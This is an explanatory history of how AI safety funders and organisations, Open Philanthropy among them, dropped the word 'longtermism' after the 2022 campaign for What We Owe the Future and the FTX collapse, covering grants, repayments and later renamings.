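# How AI safety distanced itself from longtermism after What We Owe the Future and FTX

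## Longtermism, AI safety and their shared funders before August 2022

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. The term was coined by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most. AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. People can work on AI safety without being longtermists, and vice versa, but the two shared donors, above all Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. From 2021, Open Philanthropy made its AI grants through a portfolio it called "Longtermism".

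Many funders and organisations stopped using the word "longtermism" after the publicity campaign for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022 and the collapse that November of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another of the movement's main donors. People disagree about whether anything else changed, and part of that disagreement stems from how AI safety came to be called longtermist.

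### The argument for longtermism

MacAskill's argument has four steps:

1. People who will live in the future count morally.
2. There could be very many of them, and their lives could be very good.
3. What people do now can affect whether those lives happen and how well they go.
4. So making the world better for future generations is a key priority of our time.

Few people deny that future people matter, but they disagree about how much. Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year on wellbeing itself, an injury to a child 500 years from now counts about 2.6 million times less than the same injury today. MacAskill rejects that kind of discounting. He wanted a definition of longtermism that excluded even a 1.5% rate, at which nothing beyond the next few centuries would matter in practice. His principle still allows parents to favor their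 own children over strangers.

If humanity lasts for 1% of the billion or so years that the Earth should stay habitable, and each century has about as many people as recent ones, roughly a quadrillion people will live in the future. That would be ten thousand for every person who has lived so far.

Whether anyone can predictably affect lives so far off is a harder question, since most of what people do leaves little trace after a century. Extinction is the clear exception because it cuts off every later generation, which is why longtermists have paid so much attention to engineered pandemics and AI. They also hope for or fear trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is rather than in whether humanity survives, such as a cruel set of values becoming permanent. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, doubted that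 any of this gave clear practical guidance. He accepted that most of his organisation's impact might fall on future generations. But he thought that people who took solid opportunities to do good, such as those who developed the steam engine, had a better record than people who acted on uncertain theories about the far future, even when both were judged by their effects on the far future.

The word "a" in "a key priority" makes the claim milder than MacAskill's original definition. When he proposed the term "longtermism" in October 2017, he defined it as the view that the most important determinant of the value of our actions is how they affect the very long-run future. He later renamed that claim strong longtermism, on which the long-term future is *the* key priority. He thought that policymakers and much of the public would find the milder view attractive, while even some supporters of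 strong longtermism found it unintuitive. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* condenses the paper in which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defend strong longtermism, and distinguishes its thesis about which actions are best from its thesis about which actions people ought to take. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism*, a web page that predates the book, uses the word for a whole set of ethical views and gives MacAskill's two definitions as examples.

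The difference matters a lot for AI safety. Someone who holds the milder view can fund both mosquito nets and AI safety research, but a person who holds the strong view and thinks AI could end humanity has a reason to put that research ahead of almost everything else.

### Effective altruism, existential risk and global catastrophic risk

Longtermism developed within effective altruism, but many effective altruists are not longtermists. The movement does not prescribe whom to help. Some members give to malaria charities, some campaign against cages for hens, and some work on AI.

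An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Longtermism is a moral view, and before 2017 people in the movement had no word for it and spoke of "people interested in x-risk reduction". MacAskill disliked the phrase partly because it was clumsy and partly because it described the wrong people. Someone who thought extinction likely enough this century could work hard to prevent it for the sake of the present generation, without any special interest in the long term. People who cared a great deal about the far future might also work on political institutions or moral values rather than extinction.

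A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, including disasters from which humanity would recover, but people have used the term in several ways. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) gave Open Philanthropy's definition as a risk bad enough "to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse, with outcomes ranging from a dramatic slowdown in living standards to extinction. So the term the funder used as an alternative to the language of longtermism was already defined by long-term effects.

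Nick Beckstead, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, found the field's terminology muddled, so *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) refers instead to events that kill hundreds of millions of people and events that kill everyone. He disagreed with colleagues in the field who held that only extinction mattered for the far future because humanity would recover from anything less. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the smaller kind of catastrophe is fifty times likelier than extinction, and civilisation has a one in fifty chance of never fully recovering from it, the two threaten the long-term future equally. Beckstead gave no such figures, but he guessed that the two threats were roughly comparable for pandemics, nuclear war and most other dangers. He made a possible exception for AI, where extinction might not be so much less likely than a lesser disaster.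 Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had argued that an AI could seek out the survivors whom a plague or a war would miss. AI was therefore an obvious cause to consider for a donor who cared above all about extinction.

### How AI safety came under the heading

Open Philanthropy started as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff took up AI in 2014, three years before the word "longtermism" existed, as one of several global catastrophic risks they were considering. Alexander Berger judged the risks by how much harm they threatened, how much a donor could do about them, and how few others were funding work on them. He ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering second, and AI third,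 at a lower level of funding. Berger reported that most academic AI researchers saw no substantial risk in the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents, while MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought that people should prepare now. He was inclined to defer to the majority, but could find no rigorous public assessment to support its lack of concern. Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he rated the cause considerably higher, because the stakes could justify the work even if it had a low probability of having any effect.

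In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, from October 2014, Karnofsky (2014) described a search for causes in two broad categories, U.S. policy and global catastrophic risks, with AI still behind biosecurity and geoengineering. Work on a single grant did much to raise AI's priority. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reports that staff put significant time into a $1.2 million grant on risks from advanced AI, came to think the cause could occupy a full-time employee, and began working with Daniel Dewey on a trial basis. In March 2016, Open Philanthropy's page *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) listed two focus areas, biosecurity and AI.

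Open Philanthropy began sorting its giving by moral worldview only afterwards. By early 2018 it planned to divide its capital into buckets, each judged by its own standard, because a single standard would have sent nearly all the money to whichever worldview counted the most beneficiaries. It expected at least half the capital to go to a group of "long-termist" buckets, mostly for work on catastrophic risks.

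In June 2021 Open Philanthropy built the division into its management by making Berger co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and the effort to recruit more people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future, all under "longtermism". Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, under "Global Health and Wellbeing". In announcing his promotion, Open Philanthropy explained that it had stopped calling Berger's side "near-termist" partly because the word suggested that his team placed no value on future generations. Berger's staff judged grants roughly by how much they increased health or wellbeing worldwide, and expected recognisable results within about ten years. Karnofsky's staff judged them by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, and accepted that some key premises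 might not become clear for decades.

Karnofsky and Berger (2022), in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, called Open Philanthropy's two portfolios "a new way of describing our work". Longtermism was the smaller portfolio by money that year. Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021, and announced $300 million for charities that GiveWell recommends. The AI money went to Redwood Research for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on computing trends, and to two policy groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Longtermist language was also in use well beyond the portfolio names. A "Longtermist EA Movement-Building" team paid for recruitment, one staff member wrote about "longtermist AI governance", and the eligibility rules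 for early-career grants described applicants as people "interested in improving the long-term future".

Other organisations were also adopting the term "long-term". In March 2020 the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale and had published a research agenda on conflict and advanced AI, became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name was confusing and grandiose for a small group, and that the United Kingdom, where it had moved, protects the term "institute". The staff left "suffering" out of the new name because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. They chose "long-term risk" as a more neutral term, from a list that began with over 600 ideas. At the same time, they stopped using the brand of their parent body, the Effective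 Altruism Foundation, because they had handed off their community building in 2018 and outsiders could confuse the foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism. At least one group with an interest in AI had therefore dropped the effective altruism brand for practical reasons more than two years before FTX failed.

People in AI safety did not have to be longtermists. A one in a hundred chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eighty million expected deaths, without counting future people. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2018 that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth the cost for the current generation alone. Many of the mainstream researchers whom Berger described in 2014 wanted to prepare for accidents in crucial systems and for AI-enabled crime. Neither worry depends on a view about distant generations, though Berger did not count these dangers as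 global catastrophes. But the long-term argument mattered to Karnofsky, who did most to bring AI into Open Philanthropy. He wrote in 2014 that without his view about future generations, he would probably have favoured aid to the world's poor over work on catastrophic risks, and would have been far more interested in animal welfare.

### Substantive and cosmetic change

A change is substantive if it alters who gets funding, whom organisations recruit, what work people do or what reasons they believe, and cosmetic if it alters only names and public wording.

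A hypothetical foundation's Long-Term Future Programme supports six AI researchers and four historians who study how societies' values become fixed for centuries. The change would be substantive if the foundation renamed the programme "Catastrophic Risks", decided that a bad set of values did not count as a catastrophe in the new sense, and ended the historians' grants. It would be cosmetic if a university centre replaced "longtermism" with "global risk" on its website but still hired from the same pool of applicants and paid for the same projects, and its director still ranked them by their likely effect on the next million years.

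Real cases are harder to classify. A director's private reasons leave no public record, unlike grants and job advertisements. A change in wording can also become substantive by changing who applies. For example, a fellowship about preventing disasters may attract people who would have ignored one about the far future, or the reverse.

By this test, Open Philanthropy's adoption of the label in 2021 was largely cosmetic. It had worked on AI and biosecurity as a pair since 2016 and had planned since 2018 to judge such grants by their long-term effects, and Karnofsky and Berger had been dividing the work between them for some time before the promotion. Recruitment might be an exception, since offering money to people who want to improve the long-term future may well attract a different group than offering it to people who want to make AI safe.

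## The 2022 book campaign and the FTX collapse

Until 2022, the word "longtermism" was used mostly by philosophers, grantmakers and effective altruists. MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* to introduce it to everyone else. He began the book in 2017, the year he proposed the word, and worked on it full-time from 2020. By publication, he was also advising a new fund that gave money from the cryptocurrency fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, to longtermist projects. The book came out in the United States on 16 August 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

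### The campaign

In *Announcing What We Owe The Future* on 30 March 2022, MacAskill (2022) told the movement's members that he wanted to use the book's launch as a "springboard for wider promotion of longtermism". He hoped that journalists would start talking about the idea, and that the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals.

The plan depended on the New York Times bestseller list. Pre-orders count as first-week sales on the list, so several months of them can put a book there in its first week. A place on the list brings press attention and more buyers. MacAskill cited a 2004 study in which it raised sales by 57% for first-time authors and by 13 or 14% on average over a book's first year. Pre-orders would also persuade shops to stock the book. He feared they would see it as "just another philosophy book", buy few copies and run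 out, as they had when Elon Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI.

William MacAskill asked effective altruists to order the book early and in hardback, which would do more for its chances of making the bestseller list. He offered video calls to eight randomly chosen buyers and gave a contact for anyone who wanted twenty copies or more. Abie Rohrig, the book's publicist, added that local effective altruism groups could use their funding to buy copies for members. Some of the early demand may therefore have come from inside the movement and been paid for by its donors, which makes the book's sales a poor measure of public interest in longtermism.

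In Britain, the publisher Oneworld won the rights to *What We Owe the Future* at auction and made it one of its most heavily promoted titles. The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations* mentions a "major PR campaign" run by the agency Riot Communications. The campaign was to include commissioned fiction about happy futures. MacAskill promised all his proceeds from the book to an effective altruism fund.

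*What We Owe the Future* received unusually wide coverage for a work of moral philosophy. In *Media*, MacAskill lists a TIME cover story, a New Yorker profile and interviews with Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss, Sam Harris and Tyler Cowen, all from August 2022. The New York Times ran an adapted extract on the cover of its Sunday Opinion section, and MacAskill appeared on *The Daily Show*. The philosopher Alice Crary calls this publicity the "coming out party" of a tradition that few people outside Silicon Valley and elite universities had noticed, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*.

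The campaign also made MacAskill the public face of the idea, which he did not entirely want. When a member of the movement's online forum asked whether he saw himself as a representative of longtermism, he said he spoke only for himself. But he knew people saw him as one, and he expected the profiles and the book's success to make that worse.

### Objections to the marketing

Within weeks, Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction, complained that the campaign was selling something milder than its organisers believed. In *Selling "longtermism"*, published in the magazine *Salon* on 10 September, Torres (2022) pointed to MacAskill's 2019 explanation of why he used the word "longtermism" for the milder of his two claims. MacAskill had written that the milder claim appealed to the public, and that the movement would "achieve most of what we want to achieve"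 if people accepted it.

Torres also noticed that the book hardly mentions digital people, conscious beings who would live in computer simulations. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves had estimated that the Milky Way could hold about 10^45 of them, and the argument for longtermism gets stronger as the number of possible future people grows. When a Reddit user asked why the book said so little about them, MacAskill replied that the topic was important but he had run out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill thought the idea would sound too strange.

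The first charge rests on MacAskill's published words, while the second is a guess about his motives. Torres supported the second charge with examples of the movement's concern for its image, such as a Centre for Effective Altruism guide to answering journalists, but these examples don't show why one topic was missing from the book.

The figure that critics quote most often, a promotional budget of $10 million, also comes from Torres. One of Torres's articles gives it simply as the approximate budget. Another makes a narrower claim, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge. According to that person, MacAskill's team had "floated" $10 million as a ceiling, partly thanks to money from Dustin Moskovitz, and had hired several PR firms, one of them for $12,000 a month. Commenters on the movement's forum did not believe this. One calculated that, at $12,000 a month, almost 140 firms would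 have to work for six months to use up $10 million. That shows only that agency fees could not account for the whole sum, which could also have included advertising. Another commenter pointed out that the publisher might have paid for some of the promotion. Neither Torres nor the commenters presented financial records. If true, the narrower claim about the $10 million establishes only that the team discussed a budget that large, not that it spent the money.

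After FTX failed, the political scientist Rob Reich, who had sat on GiveWell's board until 2019, and his colleague Lorenzo Manuali reviewed the book for the journal *Democracy*. In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, they argued that if MacAskill believed strong longtermism, few readers would accept his view. An early version of his paper with Greaves held that people deciding what to do can often ignore the effects of their actions over the first hundred or even thousand years. If he believed only that future people matter significantly, he was repeating common sense and did not need a new word for it. They concluded that he had shaped the book's argument around public relations.

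A third possibility is that MacAskill believed the strong claim but defended the weaker one in public because it is easier to prove and is enough to justify what he wants people to do. His appendix does explain that there are two views and that the book defends only the milder one, but an appendix is an odd place for such an important distinction. MacAskill also told a reporter that he and Greaves removed the passage about ignoring the first century from later versions of their paper because they worried it was misleading. He did not say that they had found a mistake in the argument.

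Reich and Manuali thought that concern for people alive now and in the near future was enough to justify most of the book's practical conclusions, including more work on AI safety. They still credited MacAskill with drawing attention to AI and extinction. Some readers of the New York Times extract were puzzled that MacAskill called the philosophy hard to accept, because it seemed obvious to them.

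### The complaint about AI

People inside the movement objected instead to the book's treatment of AI and of longtermist priorities. MacAskill discusses AI mainly in his chapter on value lock-in, the danger that one set of values becomes permanent. A forum commenter called the book "really quite confused about AI Risk" and complained that it would mislead readers by describing a way of setting priorities that almost nobody in the longtermist part of the movement followed.

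Others had worried before publication that the argument was a detour, and that if AI might kill everyone within a few decades, the movement should simply tell people so. MacAskill mentioned this concern in his post on publication day, called it very reasonable, and answered that campaigners could talk about both future generations and near-term catastrophe. He told a reader who wanted clearer priorities that working out the size of the risk from AI would take another book, which would date faster than the one he had tried to write.

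MacAskill was also less worried about AI than many of the people who wanted a more urgent message, so part of the dispute over how the book presented AI was a disagreement about the risk itself. He thought that AI systems would help with safety research, that governments were cautious about new technology, and that society would respond as the danger became clearer. He doubted that human-level AI was very near, although he thought much of the risk lay in the scenarios where it was.

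The exchange took place in August 2022, when longtermism was getting its best publicity and FTX had not yet collapsed. Some people already wanted to argue for AI safety without relying on longtermism, for reasons unrelated to Bankman-Fried. A few forum comments are not enough to tell how many people in the field agreed.

### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2012. *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald, describes a lunch at which Bankman-Fried said he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by making a lot of money and giving most of it away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". Bankman-Fried went into finance and then into cryptocurrency, where he founded the trading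 firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. His fortune was once estimated at more than $22 billion.

MacAskill and Bankman-Fried stayed close. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that MacAskill had texted Musk to try to interest him in buying Twitter together with Bankman-Fried. The messages became public during Twitter's lawsuit against Musk.

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022, a month before MacAskill announced his book, and planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill was an adviser. Its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried made the longtermist argument himself when the fund launched, in a tweet quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks, saying that "trillions of people" could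 live great lives if the present generation left a better world behind.

By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. FTX Future Fund (2022) divided them by area:

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
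| "Other" | 17 | $16 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million |
| Six smaller areas together | 60 | about $22 million |

AI received more grants than any other area but only about 15% of the money, much less than the effective altruism movement itself received. AI's real share was probably somewhat higher, because some of the money for recruitment and education also brought people into AI safety.

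Most of the FTX Future Fund's AI grants were small because of how it chose them. The fund had given more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through regrantors. One grant paid $37,500 for an individual's research on AI safety, and another paid up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course for as many as 100 students. The largest AI grant the fund described was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Another grant, of $1.5 million, was for the mathematician Lionel Levine's group at Cornell University to work on alignment.

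The fund used some of the money to promote longtermism. It put $900,000 into a blogging prize meant to start a broader public conversation about effective altruism and longtermism, the same year MacAskill's team was trying to do so with a book.

The two largest grants went to organisations close to the fund's advisers. Longview Philanthropy received $15 million for its own grantmaking on nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research and other longtermist issues. The Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million. The Deccan Herald reported that MacAskill and Beckstead were both trustees of the Centre and that Longview listed both as advisers. According to the *Radical Philosophy* essay, roughly another $7 million went to fellowships, prizes and similar grants at organisations to which MacAskill had ties. The grants were published openly, and other longtermist donors might well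 have supported the same groups, but the grants gave journalists an easy conflict of interest to report.

It is unclear how much the fund gave away in total. According to Kahn, it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (ChainCatcher, 2022), a cryptocurrency newswire item relaying the fund's own information, counts the $160 million as the staff's grants alone and adds over $50 million from regrantors. In October the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) cites a claim of $190 million for the Foundation and related nonprofits.

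The larger Future Fund total is probably the amount promised and the smaller one the amount paid. If so, when FTX failed, the fund still owed more than half of what it had promised. Nobody outside the fund could confirm this at the time, because many grants were due in instalments over several years.

### Unpaid grants and repayments

Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) dates the team's resignation to Thursday, 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, while Kahn places it on the Friday. MacAskill and Beckstead were among those who left. In an open letter, the team apologised to grantees, warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments, and questioned whether the business behind the money had been legitimate.

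The money stopped at once because the fund had no endowment. A month earlier Bankman-Fried had told the New York Times that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he did not have enough ready cash to set one up. Anyone waiting for another instalment therefore depended on the continued success of one company. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had received a third of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation when it learned that the rest was on hold. Our World in Data, a research site, lost nothing because its trustees had turned down $7.5 million from the Future Fund after checking where the money came from.

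Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover gifts to repay creditors. The biggest known repayment in the movement came from Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the donation pledge Giving What We Can. Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, reported in November 2023 that FTX had asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement with the charity's American arm. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the total for its American and British arms as $26,786,503, the same amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

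The collapse also affected AI safety groups. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the field's discussion takes place. Lightcone says it received about $4 million from FTX and had spent nearly all of it before the collapse. It offered FTX's bankruptcy estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

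Two investigations looked into Effective Ventures. In one, Mintz, a law firm hired by the charity, interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures kept the details private, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of people who had not agreed to publication. It acknowledged that people might have concerns beyond whether anyone had known of a crime.

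Britain's Charity Commission opened an inquiry into a charity backed by FTX in December 2022. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reports that the Commission was concerned about two trustees with links to the FTX Foundation, but found no evidence of improper conduct. The Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest. These findings clear the charity of complicity but leave open whether its leaders should have been more suspicious of a donor whose money came from a lightly regulated industry.

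Effective Ventures also announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations over the next year or two, partly because the events of 2022 had shown the drawbacks of running so many of them together.

### How the scandal reached longtermism

Most of the first press reports blamed effective altruism. Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) predicted that the collapse would hurt the movement's reputation, and that of earning to give in particular, more than it would hurt the grantees. Earning to give was the most direct connection, since Bankman-Fried had often told reporters that it was why he went into finance. Neither Kahn's article nor the one in the Deccan Herald uses the word "longtermism", although both describe the fund's interest in the distant future or in speculative catastrophes.

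The collapse drew attention to longtermism because the fund's money was meant for longtermist causes and because MacAskill, whom TIME had presented in August as the idea's advocate, had ties to the fund. News coverage in November described how he had advised it and had known Bankman-Fried for ten years. MacAskill made the connection himself, tweeting that some of Bankman-Fried's goodwill had come from "association with ideas I have spent my career promoting" and that he was ashamed if that goodwill had laundered fraud.

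Critics also argued that if the future could contain trillions of people, even a tiny increase in humanity's chance of survival might seem to outweigh almost any harm done today, including theft from a million customers. Kahn reported the charge that the movement thought the end justified the means. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* goes further, arguing that longtermist arithmetic could excuse the death of millions. It concedes that not all longtermists contemplate such things, but says that even those who reject them offer few safeguards.

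MacAskill replied on Twitter that "a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". He quoted passages in which he and Toby Ord, another of the movement's founders, had warned against such reasoning before the scandal. The passages are a weaker defence than they look because, as Kahn observed, they rest partly on the claim that bad publicity would damage the cause. Someone who expects to keep a fraud secret has no reason to fear bad publicity.

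Still, nothing in these reports shows that Bankman-Fried took customers' money because of a calculation about future generations. A donor who cares only about malaria could also earn to give, and could also be tempted to cheat for the cause. The argument that longtermism in particular encouraged the fraud depends on the vast number of possible future people. That argument is about what the view could justify, and is not evidence of what happened at FTX.

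Critics also said the movement had been careless about where its money came from. Kerry Vaughan, who had left the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019 and later broke with the movement, tweeted that MacAskill had earlier courted Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. American prosecutors charged Delo in 2020 over the exchange's weak controls on money laundering, and he later pleaded guilty. By Vaughan's account, MacAskill then stopped mentioning Delo as a donor but went on praising Bankman-Fried. In her *Radical Philosophy* essay, Crary agreed with journalists who saw a pattern of longtermists flattering rich donors without asking how they got rich.

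The Centre for Effective Altruism hired a crisis communications firm, Portland, and the Centre's director, Max Dalton, condemned the alleged conduct as contrary to the movement's principles. In its filings with the British regulator, the Centre had already listed the loss of major donors and damage to its reputation among its main risks, and both had now happened within a week.

Dustin Moskovitz was harsher than the Centre. He tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient rationalisation for it, and that either was bad. With the Future Fund gone, many of the movement's organisations depended more heavily on Moskovitz's money, so his opinion of the brand mattered more than any journalist's.

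MacAskill, who had done the most to make longtermism publicly known, said little for some months after the collapse and was not there to defend it. The law firm investigating Effective Ventures had strongly advised him not to write about FTX until it finished, and he put off writing about other subjects as well. When he returned to the forum in 2023, he wrote that he had not known about the misuse of customers' funds, that he would leave the board of Effective Ventures' British charity once it had recruited more trustees, and that he wanted to distance himself from the idea that he was the face of effective altruism.

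## What was renamed from 2023 on, and the reasons given

About a year after FTX failed, the word "longtermism" no longer appeared in the names of Open Philanthropy's teams or of a public fund that had opened in the same month as MacAskill's book. On 27 November 2023, Barnes (2023) listed three new names in the movement in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* and guessed that concern about publicity explained almost all of the shift. Other organisations changed names between 2023 and 2025, some for reasons that had little to do with longtermism.

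Where the table gives a date as "by", the new name was in use on that date and may be older.

| Organisation | Old name | New name | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | General Longtermism team | Existential Security team | Spring 2023 | More descriptive, and closer to the team's focus |
| Open Philanthropy | Longtermism team | Global Catastrophic Risks team | By autumn 2023 | None given with the new name |
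| Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | By 29 September 2023 | None on the team's page; a staff member later defended the new term |
| Giving What We Can | "Creating a better future" (a cause area) | "Reducing global catastrophic risks" | By November 2023 | Room for donors with different values |
| Longview Philanthropy | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | By November 2023 | None given for the name |
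| Legal Priorities Project | The same | Institute for Law & AI | Between May 2023 and July 2024 | It had decided to work only on AI |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | EA Global: Bay Area | EA Global: Bay Area (Global Catastrophic Risks) | February 2024 only | Funders and most attendees already had that focus |
| Open Philanthropy | Potential Risks from Advanced AI (a programme) | Navigating Transformative AI | 15 October 2025 | To cover AI's benefits, and to correct the impression that the funder opposed AI |
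| Open Philanthropy | The same | Coefficient Giving | 18 November 2025 | It now worked with many donors, and people confused it with other bodies |

Only four of the nine old names contained the word "longtermism", and all four were out of use by the end of November 2023. Only one of the permanently dropped names contained "effective altruism".

### Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams

In early 2022 the Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment into the movement had both "longtermist" and "EA" in its name. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, argued that the time of longtermists working on important projects was scarcer than money. The team's later name, "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", kept both terms.

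By autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy was using neither old name. When it advertised jobs on the movement's forum on 29 September 2023, it called the team Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building and gave the old name in a footnote. The advertisement is now listed as Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles* (2023), because the forum account now uses the funder's newer name. On the application page for the same jobs, Open Philanthropy introduced the whole division as the Global Catastrophic Risks team, "formerly known as the Longtermism team", but didn't explain the change.

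The division's stated purpose changed along with its name. In 2021 Karnofsky's staff had judged grants by how much they raised the chance of a very long-lasting, good future. In 2023 the division's purpose was to reduce "the chances of events that might cause major harm on a global scale". Open Philanthropy had returned to "global catastrophic risk", a term it used before it adopted "longtermism", but its 2014 definition of the term had required a threat to humanity's very long-term trajectory. A pandemic that killed two billion people and left civilisation otherwise intact would meet the 2023 description but not the 2014 definition.

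The recruitment team's aim shifted in the same direction. Under Karnofsky, it was meant to increase the number of people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future. On its page for the renamed team, Open Philanthropy says it wants more people "who aim to prevent catastrophic events", especially in biosecurity and AI. A virologist who fears a laboratory accident in the next decade fits the new description even if they have never thought about the far future. The page keeps some of the old language, including a reference to protecting the future of human civilisation.

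Claire Zabel's reply to Barnes, two days after his post, came closest to explaining the change, though she was discussing the words recruiters use, not the team's name. In her experience, people doing outreach mostly cared about catastrophic risks or AI and wanted to interest others in those problems, but the terms they had inherited drew attention to other things. She had also come to expect powerful AI sooner, which made her favour "GCR" more. She still thought "effective altruism" and "longtermism" were useful words for what they refer to, but that the movement had used them moderately too broadly. She wanted to shift a medium-sized share of recruitment away from effective altruism for a few years and leave the rest as it was.

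Zabel said that publicity was not her main reason, and that she had drafted her argument and shown it to others in summer 2022, before FTX failed, although she didn't publish it until 2023. This is good evidence about her own views but weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy's decision. By the time the new names appeared, the collapse had given every organisation in the movement another reason to drop the old ones, so Open Philanthropy could have adopted her proposal because it had become convenient.

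Open Philanthropy also applied the new label to older grants. In July 2022 it gave Aaron Mayer $85,000 for projects to grow the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects* lists the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a heading the funder adopted later. Anyone who counts grants by heading will therefore find "catastrophic risk" spending from years when the funder called it something else.

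### The Longtermism Fund and Giving What We Can

The Longtermism Fund had the closest ties to the publicity campaign for *What We Owe the Future*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Giving What We Can announced the fund in August 2022. They expected the book to make longtermism much more mainstream, and they wanted to give newly interested people somewhere to donate. The fund would choose established organisations whose work was easy to explain. Its founders hoped that in the best case it might grow like GiveWell, which by then was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

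By November 2023 the fund was called the Emerging Challenges Fund. The new name could cover almost anything, and neither Giving What We Can nor Longview explains it in its description of the fund. In the same month, Giving What We Can stopped writing the fund's grant reports and public updates. It explained that it had been promoting a fund it also wanted to assess, and that it stepped back so it could judge Longview's grantmaking impartially. It then assessed and recommended the fund, which is some evidence that the reason was genuine.

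The fund's purpose did not change at first when it was renamed, though the new name may have affected who gave. In April 2024 Giving What We Can still described it as a fund for organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity", and still described Longview as looking for the most impactful longtermist organisations.

Later descriptions leave out the long term. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, says the fund began in August 2022 so that any donor could support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies", and mentions neither longtermism nor the fund's original name. Longview stopped accepting new donations and set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for those already in progress. It said that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention and that it is better at advising major donors. More than 2,000 people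 had given, and the fund had granted over $3.5 million in four years. It is impossible to tell whether the fund would have raised more under either name alone, since it used the first for little more than a year and FTX collapsed three months into that period.

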